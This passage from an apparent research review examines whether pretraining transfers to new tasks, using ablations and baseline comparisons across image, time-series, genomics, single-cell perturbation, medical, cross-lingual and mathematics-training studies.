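The orbit model is even less like a commercial language model. It was trained only on coordinates, while commercial language models are trained on physics textbooks and can quote Newton's law. Its failure is evidence about what a model learns from prediction alone, but only weak evidence about a model also trained on explanations of the physics.

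To study the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues suggested searching a model's pretraining data for every mention of an entity, finding facts that appear in only one order, and testing the model on those facts. Other researchers had already catalogued entity mentions for GPT-J and BLOOM, two models with public training data. Outsiders can't do the same for GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released its training data.

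## Tests that compare a pretrained model with a simple substitute

Researchers can rarely control what a large pretrained model learned the way they could with invented facts and simulated planets. But they can test what the pretraining contributes with an ablation, which removes the pretrained part of a system or replaces it with something simpler. If the system performs no worse, its good scores must come from something other than the pretraining.

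What such a test shows depends on the substitute:

- The same network with random weights isolates the pretraining. But large networks can be hard to train from scratch on small datasets, so this may be a weak baseline.
- A small untrained component, or nothing at all, shows whether the system needed the pretrained component.
- A simpler model of a different kind, trained only on the target data, shows whether the pretrained model is the best tool for the job. A pretrained model can lose this comparison even if pretraining helped it a great deal.

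### From text to pixels and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, tested whether pretraining on language transfers to tasks that don't involve ordinary text. They froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, a language model trained on web text. These layers do most of the model's computation. For each new task they trained only an input layer, an output layer and a few small sets of parameters, about 0.09% of the network for one of the image tasks. The tasks included recalling and combining strings of bits, evaluating nested list operations (ListOps), classifying small images, and predicting a protein's fold from its sequence.

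The frozen model roughly matched transformers trained in full on each task. It scored 38.4% on ListOps, against 38% for the fully trained transformer, 98.0% against 99.1% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 72.1% against 70.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On protein folds, with 1,195 possible answers, it scored 12.7% against 9%. On a harder version of CIFAR-10, where the model receives a greyscale image one pixel at a time, it scored 38.6% against 42%. Lu and colleagues suggested that attention layers trained on language may be suited to computation in general.

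The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. Several of the full-training results came from other papers or smaller networks. On CIFAR-10, the frozen model had 36 layers and the fully trained model had three. A frozen model with 12 layers scored 68.2%, lower than the fully trained model.

The bigger problem was the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Lu and colleagues used 0.001 for every task except protein folding. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, reran four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They picked the best rate for each version of GPT-2 on separate validation data, and averaged three runs:

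| Version of GPT-2 | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from pretrained weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training now won on all four tasks, and by at least 7 points on three of them. The original ranking had depended on an untuned learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, a fully trained transformer is close to the point where its accuracy collapses. The frozen model is less affected, presumably because so little of it can change. On the pixel-by-pixel task, full training would have come out ahead at any lower rate. On ListOps, the ranking of the four versions was different at each rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001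 and 0.001.

They also found that the code for the ListOps data cut expressions off at 512 symbols, although some ran to 2,000, and dropped the closing brackets. Nobody could have solved the long expressions, which may partly explain the original tie at 38%.

Comparing the pretrained rows of the table with the random ones measures transfer itself. Among frozen networks, pretraining on text helped on every task, by up to 10.5 points. But a frozen random network is easy to beat. When Lu and colleagues pretrained a network only to recall strings of bits, its frozen version scored 97.8% on MNIST, almost matching the one pretrained on language.

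Among fully trained networks, pretraining on text added 5.8 points on the pixel-by-pixel task and a little on MNIST. It had no clear effect on the other two tasks. On one of them, ordinary CIFAR-10, the averages differ by 0.1 points, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2, so even a one-point gain is unlikely.

The re-test therefore overturned the claim that a frozen language model matches full training, but it confirmed that pretraining on text can help with images. Rothermel and colleagues could not say which features of a task make pretraining helpful. They left out the protein task because the published code did not support it, so the re-test did not show whether the protein result would hold after tuning.

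### Forecasting with the language model removed

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity use or weekly flu cases. By 2024 several groups had built forecasting systems around language models, on the theory that a model that predicts words well might also predict numbers well. A typical system cuts the series into short stretches, converts each into a vector of the size the language model takes as input, runs the model on these vectors, and uses a linear layer to turn the output into a forecast.

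Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three popular systems of this kind. OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2, and Time-LLM uses Meta's LLaMA. They made three simplified versions of each and trained them on the same data:

1. They removed the language model and passed the converted series straight to the final layer.
2. They replaced the language model with a single attention layer that started from random weights.
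3. They replaced it with a single transformer block, also starting from random weights.

The tests used 13 datasets and two measures of error, for 26 comparisons per system. The best simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

Those totals give the simple versions three chances to beat each full system, and the results are closer when each version is compared separately. In the published results, OneFitsAll without its language model did better than the full system 13 times, did worse 11 times and tied twice. The version of Time-LLM with one transformer block did better than the full system 19 times, did worse 5 times and tied twice. This is good evidence that the language models added nothing useful, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

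The simplified versions also took much less computation to train. Time-LLM, which has 6.6 billion parameters, took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, while its simplified versions took about two minutes.

Tan and colleagues also tested the pretraining by starting CALF's language model from random weights. Across eight datasets and two measures of error, the pretrained weights gave the lower error in 7 of the 16 comparisons and the random weights in the other 9. When they kept the language model frozen, the pretrained weights gave the lower error in 14 of the 16, though never by more than about 3%. The results on images were similar. Features learned from text are better than random ones when they are kept fixed, but most of that advantage disappears once the network can learn from the target data.

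Tan and colleagues also scrambled the order of the input. If the language models helped the full systems use the order of the data, scrambling should hurt those systems more than the simplified ones. On hourly readings from electrical transformers, scrambling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of its simplified versions by 50% to 56%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the full systems were no more vulnerable to scrambling. Their flu data fit this conclusion less well, since scrambling raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and that of its simplified versions by 73% to 77%.

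A repeat of the comparison used a tenth of the training data, because pretraining might matter more when data are scarce. Time-LLM did about as well as the version without a language model. For CALF, the simplified versions did better in 12 of 14 comparisons.

Two years later, a review by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, found no established advantage for language models over specialised forecasters at extending a sequence of numbers. According to the review, language models are more promising when text contains useful information that the numbers do not yet reflect, such as a news report of an outbreak published before case counts rise, though even then using text may not improve accuracy over a specialised model. Tan and colleagues similarly limited their claim to forecasts from evenly spaced numbers, which is what they tested, and they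 suggest using language models for tasks that combine time series with text.

### Models pretrained on scientific data

Pretraining might work better when the source and target data are of the same kind. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examined genomics, satellite images and time series, three fields where developers had pretrained large models on the field's own data. The substitute was a simple model designed and tuned for each task with only that task's data, which a competent engineer might have built without pretraining.

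To do this for dozens of tasks, they automated the engineer's work. For genomics and satellite images, they started from standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. A search procedure then chose each filter's width and the spacing between the points it covers. For time series, they used linear autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones.

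| Field | Best pretrained model | Tuned model without pretraining | Standard baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks (average score, higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.694 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks (average score, higher is better) | 78.80 | 77.85 | 73.97 |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks (average error, lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.551 | 0.896 |

The forecasting row shows how much better a pretrained model can look when the baseline is weak. The standard baseline, an automated version of a classical method, used at most five earlier values. When Xu and colleagues let autoregression use up to 512, the average error fell from 0.896 to 0.551. Their 513-parameter model narrowly beat OneFitsAll, at 0.555, and came close to TTM, the best pretrained model, which has 5 million parameters. TTM is slightly ahead in the paper's averages, although Xu and colleagues write in the introduction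 that tuned autoregression matches or beats every open-source pretrained model.

Pretrained models also kept a small lead on satellite images. The real lead may be larger, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned those models themselves and, even with extra tuning, got lower scores than the original papers had reported. Larger satellite models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that they benefited from their pretraining data. In genomics, by contrast, a model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 0.697 and the 500-million-parameter version scored 0.700. The tuned networks beat the pretrained genomics models, largely because of one group of tasks about chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA.

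With only 20% of the training data for each task, the tuned model did worse than one pretrained model in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. This is still a strong result, because pretraining should help most when training data is scarce.

These results can help someone choose a model, but they don't measure transfer, because the winning networks differ from the pretrained ones in design as well as in training. Measuring transfer in genomics would require training the same model from random weights. The benchmarks also cover only prediction, while biologists often use genomics models to explore data.

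### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Researchers have looked more closely at one scientific task, predicting how a cell responds when a gene is turned up or down. Biologists can make these changes, called perturbations, with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They then count RNA molecules in individual cells to see how the activity of every other gene changed. They can't test every combination, since 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs. Developers have therefore pretrained transformers on data from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another and predict the results of experiments nobody has done.

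In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models (GEARS and CPA). scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear output stage to each. The first test used data on 100 genes activated one at a time and 124 pairs of genes activated together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half. They did this for five random splits of the pairs.

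One baseline always predicted no change from untreated cells. The other, the additive baseline, assumed that the two genes in a pair don't interact:

predicted activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

The calculation is done separately for every measured gene. Activity is on a logarithmic scale, so adding two changes amounts to multiplying their effects. Here is an invented example with two measured genes:

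| Measured gene | Untreated | A alone | B alone | Additive prediction | Observed with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Gene 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

For gene 1, the additive prediction is 2.6 + 1.7 − 2.0 = 2.3. The error over both genes is the distance between prediction and observation, √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. Predicting no change would give an error of √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.78. Gene 2 rises by 0.6, less than the 0.9 predicted by adding the two effects. Biologists call this buffering, and they would call a rise of more than 0.9 synergy.

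All seven deep models had clearly larger errors than the additive baseline over the 1,000 most active genes, even though the baseline used no data on pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result with other error measures and sets of genes.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, which biologists would most like a model to find, so the researchers tested the models on interactions separately. They identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, and none of the models was better at finding them than the baseline that predicts no change. That baseline implies an interaction wherever the additive prediction is far from the untreated level. The models rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were usually wrong. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same predictions whichever genes had been perturbed.

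In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of perturbing a gene they had never seen perturbed. Pretraining should be especially useful here, because the prediction requires some information about the new gene. One baseline always predicted the average response in the training data. The other was a linear model that represented each gene with ten numbers derived from the training data. None of the deep models that could be tested beat either baseline consistently.

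The researchers then replaced the linear model's description of each gene with the one that scGPT or scFoundation had learned during pretraining. With scGPT's descriptions, the linear model did at least as well as scGPT. It beat the average response but did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. So pretraining on ordinary cells gave the models some information about genes, but not much that was useful for this task.

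The linear model consistently beat everything else when the descriptions of the perturbed genes came instead from a separate set of perturbation experiments. In two of the three tests, those experiments used a different type of cell. This result is a positive control because it shows that the tests could detect transfer from other perturbation data.

To be fair to the models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used datasets from the papers that introduced GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation, and asked the developers of all the models to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA perform worse, so the researchers kept the original code. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately excluded from pretraining.

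### Pretrained weights against random ones

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, fine-tuned scGPT from its pretrained weights and from random weights, ten times each on three datasets. Their main score was Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from untreated cells. The two versions differed by 0.004 on average (P = 0.89). Removing scGPT's transformer also made little difference, and the smaller model trained about 20 times faster.

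That P-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.06 either side of the observed difference. Much of that width probably comes from pooling the datasets, since every model's score varies between them, so a comparison within each dataset would be more sensitive. Always predicting the average response beat scGPT by 0.10, so a gain of 0.06 from pretraining would not have been enough to match it.

Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, got similar results with the same score. They also tried random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The random forests needed a description of each gene, which came either from scGPT or from Gene Ontology, a catalogue in which biologists record what genes do:

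| Dataset | Average response | scGPT | scFoundation | Random forest with scGPT's descriptions | Random forest with Gene Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.727 | 0.739 |
| Norman | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.459 | 0.583 | 0.586 |
| Replogle K562 | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.269 | 0.421 | 0.480 |
| Replogle RPE1 | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.648 |

Csendes and colleagues also gave the random forests plain-English gene descriptions written by language models such as GPT-3.5. These worked about as well as Gene Ontology overall. They scored 0.651 on the RPE1 data, for example, and on the Norman data they gave the best score, 0.663. So text pretraining did provide useful information about genes for this task, but indirectly, through these descriptions.

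On the 20 genes that responded most, scGPT beat the average response. But those 20 often included the gene that the experimenters had targeted, and its change is easy to predict. When Csendes and colleagues removed the targeted genes, scGPT's score fell. Wong and colleagues took the average response and changed only the targeted gene, setting it to zero if the experiment turned it down and doubling it if the experiment turned it up. On the 20 genes, this rule scored higher than scGPT or at most 0.002 lower.

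### The dispute over metrics and datasets

Always predicting the average response is useless to a biologist because it gives the same answer for every gene. If this method scores higher than a sophisticated model, the test may be flawed.

Csendes and colleagues partly blame the datasets. The Adamson experiment targeted genes involved in one cellular process, and the responses are so similar, with a median correlation of 0.66 between pairs, that no model can improve much on the average. The Replogle K562 data are more varied, with a median correlation of 0.12, so good models stand out more. But scGPT and scFoundation did worse than the average on that dataset too.

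The other objection is that the scores can mislead. Workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025) explain how this happens with Pearson delta. Suppose almost any perturbation stresses a cell in the same way. The average response then captures this shared stress and correlates well with every individual response, even though it contains nothing specific to any gene. One remedy in the slides is to measure changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from untreated cells. The average response then predicts no change, so it gets no credit.

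*Diversity by Design* (2025) traces the problem to training as well as scoring. A perturbation's specific effect is diluted among thousands of measured genes, so a model trained to minimise ordinary squared error can do well by predicting nearly the same response to every perturbation. The paper proposes giving more weight to the genes that carry the signal, in both training and scoring, and placing each score on a scale between a negative and a positive baseline. A later preprint, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributes the earlier null results largely to the metrics.

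This is a good objection to comparisons with the average response, but it is weaker against the additive baseline, which makes a different prediction for every pair of genes. It also doesn't show that pretraining helps, since a deep model trained from random weights could beat an uninformative baseline just as well. The published versions of the two best-known earlier benchmarks, by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues and by Csendes and colleagues, both report Pearson delta, so a related complaint in *PerturBench* (2024), that several earlier benchmarks used only squared error, doesn't apply to them.

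By April 2026, Ahlmann-Eltze, who led the 2025 benchmark, had become more cautious. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), cites many benchmarks in which foundation models failed to beat linear baselines, and several newer ones with metrics on which the foundation models do better. The reviewers "feel the jury is still out" on perturbation prediction. The review also covers cell-type labelling, where one group found that pretraining gave no gain on test data resembling the training data but did help on smaller or less familiar datasets.

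Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, studied how well models predict the response of a cell type or species they have not seen treated. They found that scGen, a deep model without large-scale pretraining, predicts average responses better than a simple average shift does because it estimates how strongly each cell type reacts. They then estimated that strength with a formula instead, refined the direction and spread of the response, and significantly beat scGen on eight of nine metrics across four datasets.

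The larger benchmark, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 metrics. Its results partly support both sides. For pairs of genes, additive and linear baselines often beat the deep models when the training data included one or both genes. Predictions from fine-tuned foundation models again varied too little, and scGPT's predictions moved closer to the average response the longer it trained.

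But the ranking changed with the metric. For unseen single genes, PerturbNet, a deep model, was by far the best at identifying which genes respond most, with an average overlap of 0.56 between its list and the real one. Most other methods failed at this on several datasets. Li and colleagues class PerturbNet as a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its data, not a foundation model. They think it succeeded because it predicts a whole population of cells instead of a single average. This result is evidence for deep learning on this task, but not for transfer from large-scale pretraining. Repeating Wong and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and random weights with the newer metrics would test for such transfer directly.

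## Comparisons of a language model before and after specialised training

Most of the tests on cells and satellite images compared models that differed in design as well as in training. Language models often allow a cleaner comparison. A developer trains a public model further on medical articles or maths problems and releases the result, so anyone can give both versions the same questions. The two versions have the same architecture and initial pretraining and differ only in the extra training.

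Comparing a language model before and after training on medical text shows what that training adds to a model already trained on a large part of the internet, which includes medical text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how useful medical text would be to a model that had never been trained on any.

### Medical models and medical questions

Several groups have built medical versions of public language models by continuing their pretraining on clinical guidelines and articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They typically reported better results on medical questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these models with the models they came from, on 13 sets of exam-style questions with fixed answer options.

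Each prompt had a layout for the question and, in the main test, three sample questions with answers. For each model and question set, they tried up to 110 combinations of layout and samples on separate validation questions and kept the best. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models each time. They counted a win or a loss for the medical model if the middle 95% of those differences excluded zero, and a tie otherwise.

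On average, the seven medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons with their base models, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. In total, they had 11 wins, 44 ties and 34 losses. Two small models, MediTron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, accounted for 22 of the losses. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without sample questions, and neither it nor its base model scored well.

Many of the losses seem to come from the format of the answers. The main test required an exact match with the correct option, so a model that rambled or picked two options got no credit. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models' output to an answer letter, the losses fell from 34 to 13, while the wins fell only from 11 to 10. The medical training still gave no consistent gain, but the evidence that it damaged the models' medical knowledge is weak.

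Exam questions also don't represent clinical work well. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten medical models and added questions about real clinical notes, such as what an abbreviation means in a particular sentence. When the prompt included three sample questions, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on these clinical questions, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. These figures cover only 30 comparisons because the notes in five of the eight question sets were too long to leave room for samples.

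Without samples in the prompt, Jeong and colleagues could use all eight sets, and the results were more even. The specialised models won 28% of comparisons, tied 36% and lost 36%. Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B did especially well, gaining around 20 points or more on some sets. But their base model, Meta's Llama-2-70B, had no training in following instructions, and the researchers suspect that it often failed to give a proper answer without samples to copy. With samples, Med42-v1 still won two of its three comparisons, but Clinical-Camel won none of its three and lost two.

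### How the earlier gains arose

Jeong and colleagues showed that two common shortcuts can make a medical model look better than it is. One is to find the prompt that works best for the medical model and also use it for the general model it was trained from. Small differences in prompt layout can greatly affect scores. On one test of clinical knowledge, the best layouts for Clinical-Camel and Llama-2-70B differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". When both models used the prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% of the exam comparisons and lost none. When each model used the prompts chosen for it, Clinical-Camel won none and lost 36.4%.

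The other shortcut is to leave out error bars and call the model with the higher score the winner. Some of the medical-image question sets had only 25 questions, so one answer moved the score by 4 points. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that reads images as well as text, won 62.5% of its comparisons on raw scores but only 12.5% when a win had to be statistically significant.

In the 2024 version of the study, the two shortcuts together raised the medical language models' win rate from 9.4% to 70.5% on exam questions asked without examples in the prompt. The shortcuts were also normal practice. Of the nine papers that introduced the medical models covered in the extended version, six compared the model with its own base, and none tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

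In the extended study, medical pretraining transferred to exam questions, but the benefit was small and appeared reliably only after further training on the same kind of question. The researchers fine-tuned each pair of models on the training questions that come with the exam sets, then tested them again. The medical versions won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, with an average advantage of 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties.

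One likely reason for such small gains is that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material. Open collections of pretraining text often include PubMed articles. Older language models such as BERT, which were pretrained without them, did improve on medical tasks after extra training on medical text. If this explanation is right, the null result reflects the newer models' earlier training, and medical text could still help a model that had not been trained on it.

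The most recent base models in either study are from Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, so the results don't cover medical versions of later models. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that newer models might benefit from medical training, and that their study tested only questions with fixed answers. A medical model could be better at writing a reply to a patient without scoring any higher on these tests.

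### Arabic training and other languages

A gain after specialised training can also mislead if nobody checks how far it extends. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tested whether training in one language improves a model most in related languages. Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese are Semitic languages that share much of their grammar, including words built around a root of consonants, but Amharic and Maltese use scripts very different from Arabic's.

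The researchers fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects, then tested them in the other three Semitic languages. They also tested them in three control languages unrelated to Arabic: Japanese, Korean and French. The questions came from Belebele, a benchmark with the same passages and questions in more than 100 languages. This let the researchers keep every version of the 100 test questions out of the training data. The averages of their results for each group of languages are:

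| Model | Semitic languages, before | After | Control languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.3% | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.7% | 71.3% | 76.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.3% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 76.3% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 62.0% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.3% | 66.7% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

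The control languages give an estimate of how much the training helps in any language, and only a gain beyond that could come from a language's relationship to Arabic. GPT-OSS-120B's score in Hebrew, which is related to Arabic, rose from 41% to 85%, but its score in French, a control, rose from 58% to 91%. Without the controls, the first row would look like strong evidence that Arabic helps with its relatives.

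Across all seven models, the Semitic languages gained 10.9 points on average and the controls gained 6.5. This isn't good evidence of a family advantage, because the Semitic languages started much lower, at 59.9% on average against 82.7%, and had more room to rise. When Haj Ahmed and colleagues used a regression to adjust for the starting score, the Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the controls, with a standard error of 3.5. This doesn't prove that being related to Arabic hurts, because the 42 results in the regression come from only seven models, two of which supply nearly all the large gains.

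Measuring the share of wrong answers that training eliminated also allows for the starting point. For GPT-OSS-120B, this share was 54% in the Semitic languages and 72% in the controls; for GPT-OSS-20B, it was 52% and 56%. By this measure too, Arabic training helped the unrelated languages at least as much as the Semitic ones.

Fine-tuning seems to have taught the GPT-OSS models how to take the test. The researchers scored each model on the probability it gave to the digits 1 to 4 immediately after the question. In an ablation, they let the original models, with no Arabic training, write out their reasoning first. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's average by 41.0 points, compared with 33.5 from fine-tuning, and GPT-OSS-20B's by 22.8, compared with 22.0. The models could evidently already understand the passages but were bad at answering immediately with a single digit. The two methods didn't have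 similar effects in every model. In Maltese, written reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 16 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 2.

Training on Arabic improved French, so some ability did transfer. The null result is that languages related to Arabic did not show the extra benefit expected of them. Every test question began with an instruction in Arabic, whatever the language of the passage, so learning to follow that instruction could have helped with all six languages. A stricter test would fine-tune the same models on the same questions in, say, Turkish, and check whether Hebrew improves just as much. Haj Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a family advantage might still appear in tasks that depend more directly on shared roots, such as inflecting words.

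### The audit of mathematics models

Mathematics is a popular subject for training models to reason because a computer can easily check the answers. Transfer from maths also matters more than transfer from most subjects, since some forecasters assume that skill in maths and code will spread to other work. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning, all strong at maths.

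They used 12 benchmarks in three groups of four. The first group was mathematics. The second was other reasoning: programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical exams. The third was tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions about format. For each benchmark they calculated a relative gain:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

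They then averaged the relative gains within each group and defined a transferability index:

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on the target group ÷ average relative gain on mathematics

An index of 50 means that the target group's relative improvement was half that of mathematics. A negative index means that the group got worse while mathematics improved.

The published results include nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and six with reinforcement learning (RL). On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index and five of the six RL models had a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models had a positive index. According to the paper's abstract, most models that succeed in maths fail to transfer their gains to other domains, but most of these failures were on the tasks that need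 little reasoning.

The audit can't show that SFT caused the losses, because the two sets of models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as chat models that already followed instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose than the six RL models, which all began as plain pretrained models. For instance, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0% on a test of following instructions, while the plain version scores 47.4%.

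### The same model with SFT and with RL

To remove this problem, Huan and colleagues trained one plain model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same 47,000 maths problems. The solutions for SFT came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer. The reward in RL depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Both methods worked on mathematics, where the average score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and to 53.8% with RL. Outside mathematics the results were:

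| Benchmark | Before | SFT | RL | Relative gain with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +35% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | +37% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | +511% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | +7% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | +9% |
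| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | +14% |

The first four rows make up the other reasoning group. With RL, their relative gains average about 148%. Those on the four maths benchmarks were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of about 176%. Dividing the first average by the second and multiplying by 100 gives an index of 83.9, a little above the 79.6 printed in the paper. Other reasoning therefore seems to have improved almost as much as mathematics.

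ACPBench accounts for 87% of the gain on other reasoning. The model started at 10.7% on that benchmark, so a rise of 55 points is a relative gain of 511%. The average relative gain on the other three benchmarks was 26%, and without ACPBench the index falls from 83.9 to 15.0.

ACPBench also distorts the comparison between the two methods. The formula gives SFT an index of 85.7, slightly higher than RL's. (The paper prints 68.6, which is also the SFT model's ACPBench score and may be a copying error.) Without ACPBench, the SFT index falls to −0.5. The highest index, 741.5, belongs to a second SFT model, which imitated shorter solutions written without long reasoning. Its index is so high because the formula divides by the gain in maths, which was very small for this model. Without ACPBench, its index is −24.9.

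The original model's score of 10.7% is lower than guessing would normally achieve on a multiple-choice test, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in a form that the scoring software recognised. Another group later measured the same model at 54.3% on ACPBench. Much of the apparent gain in planning may therefore be another case of a model learning the test's format.

Raw points are a more sensible measure of transfer. RL raised the average on the three reasoning benchmarks other than ACPBench by 9.5 points, compared with 26 points on mathematics. SFT raised the average on those three benchmarks by 0.9 points. So RL on maths did transfer to science and programming, though much less than the index suggests.

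Similarly, CoQA accounts for 88% of RL's relative gain on the tasks that need little reasoning, and removing it lowers RL's index from 29.3 to 4.6. RL mostly preserved these abilities rather than improving them. The SFT model got worse on all four benchmarks, and removing CoQA only changes its index from −41.2 to −37.4, so the harm from SFT doesn't depend on any one benchmark.

Huan and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' outputs. They asked both models for a resignation email that began by repeating the request word for word. The RL model repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT model, which had been trained on long worked solutions, wrote thousands of words about the instructions and never produced the email. The researchers also measured how far each model's word probabilities had moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.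 On the instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained on shorter solutions.

These results fit the idea that RL changes a model less because it reinforces solutions the model already produces, while SFT imposes another model's style. The experiment doesn't fully isolate that cause, though, because the SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL run's. SFT at a lower rate might have done less damage.

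### The same data in a different model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reused the same maths problems in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL again and gave the same training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They then tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of the 14, the two models moved in opposite directions. Two of those eight involve changes of less than a point, which could easily be noise. The other six are:

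| Benchmark | Change in Qwen (points) | Change in Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |

After maths training, Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma showed the reverse. A developer who had tested only one of them would have drawn conclusions that did not hold for the other.

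Unlike Qwen3-14B-Base, Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been trained to follow instructions. Gemma also learned much less from the maths problems, gaining an average of 2.2 points across four maths benchmarks while Qwen gained 12.1. Gemma therefore had less new skill to transfer, so its small losses outside maths are weak evidence about what happens when maths training succeeds.

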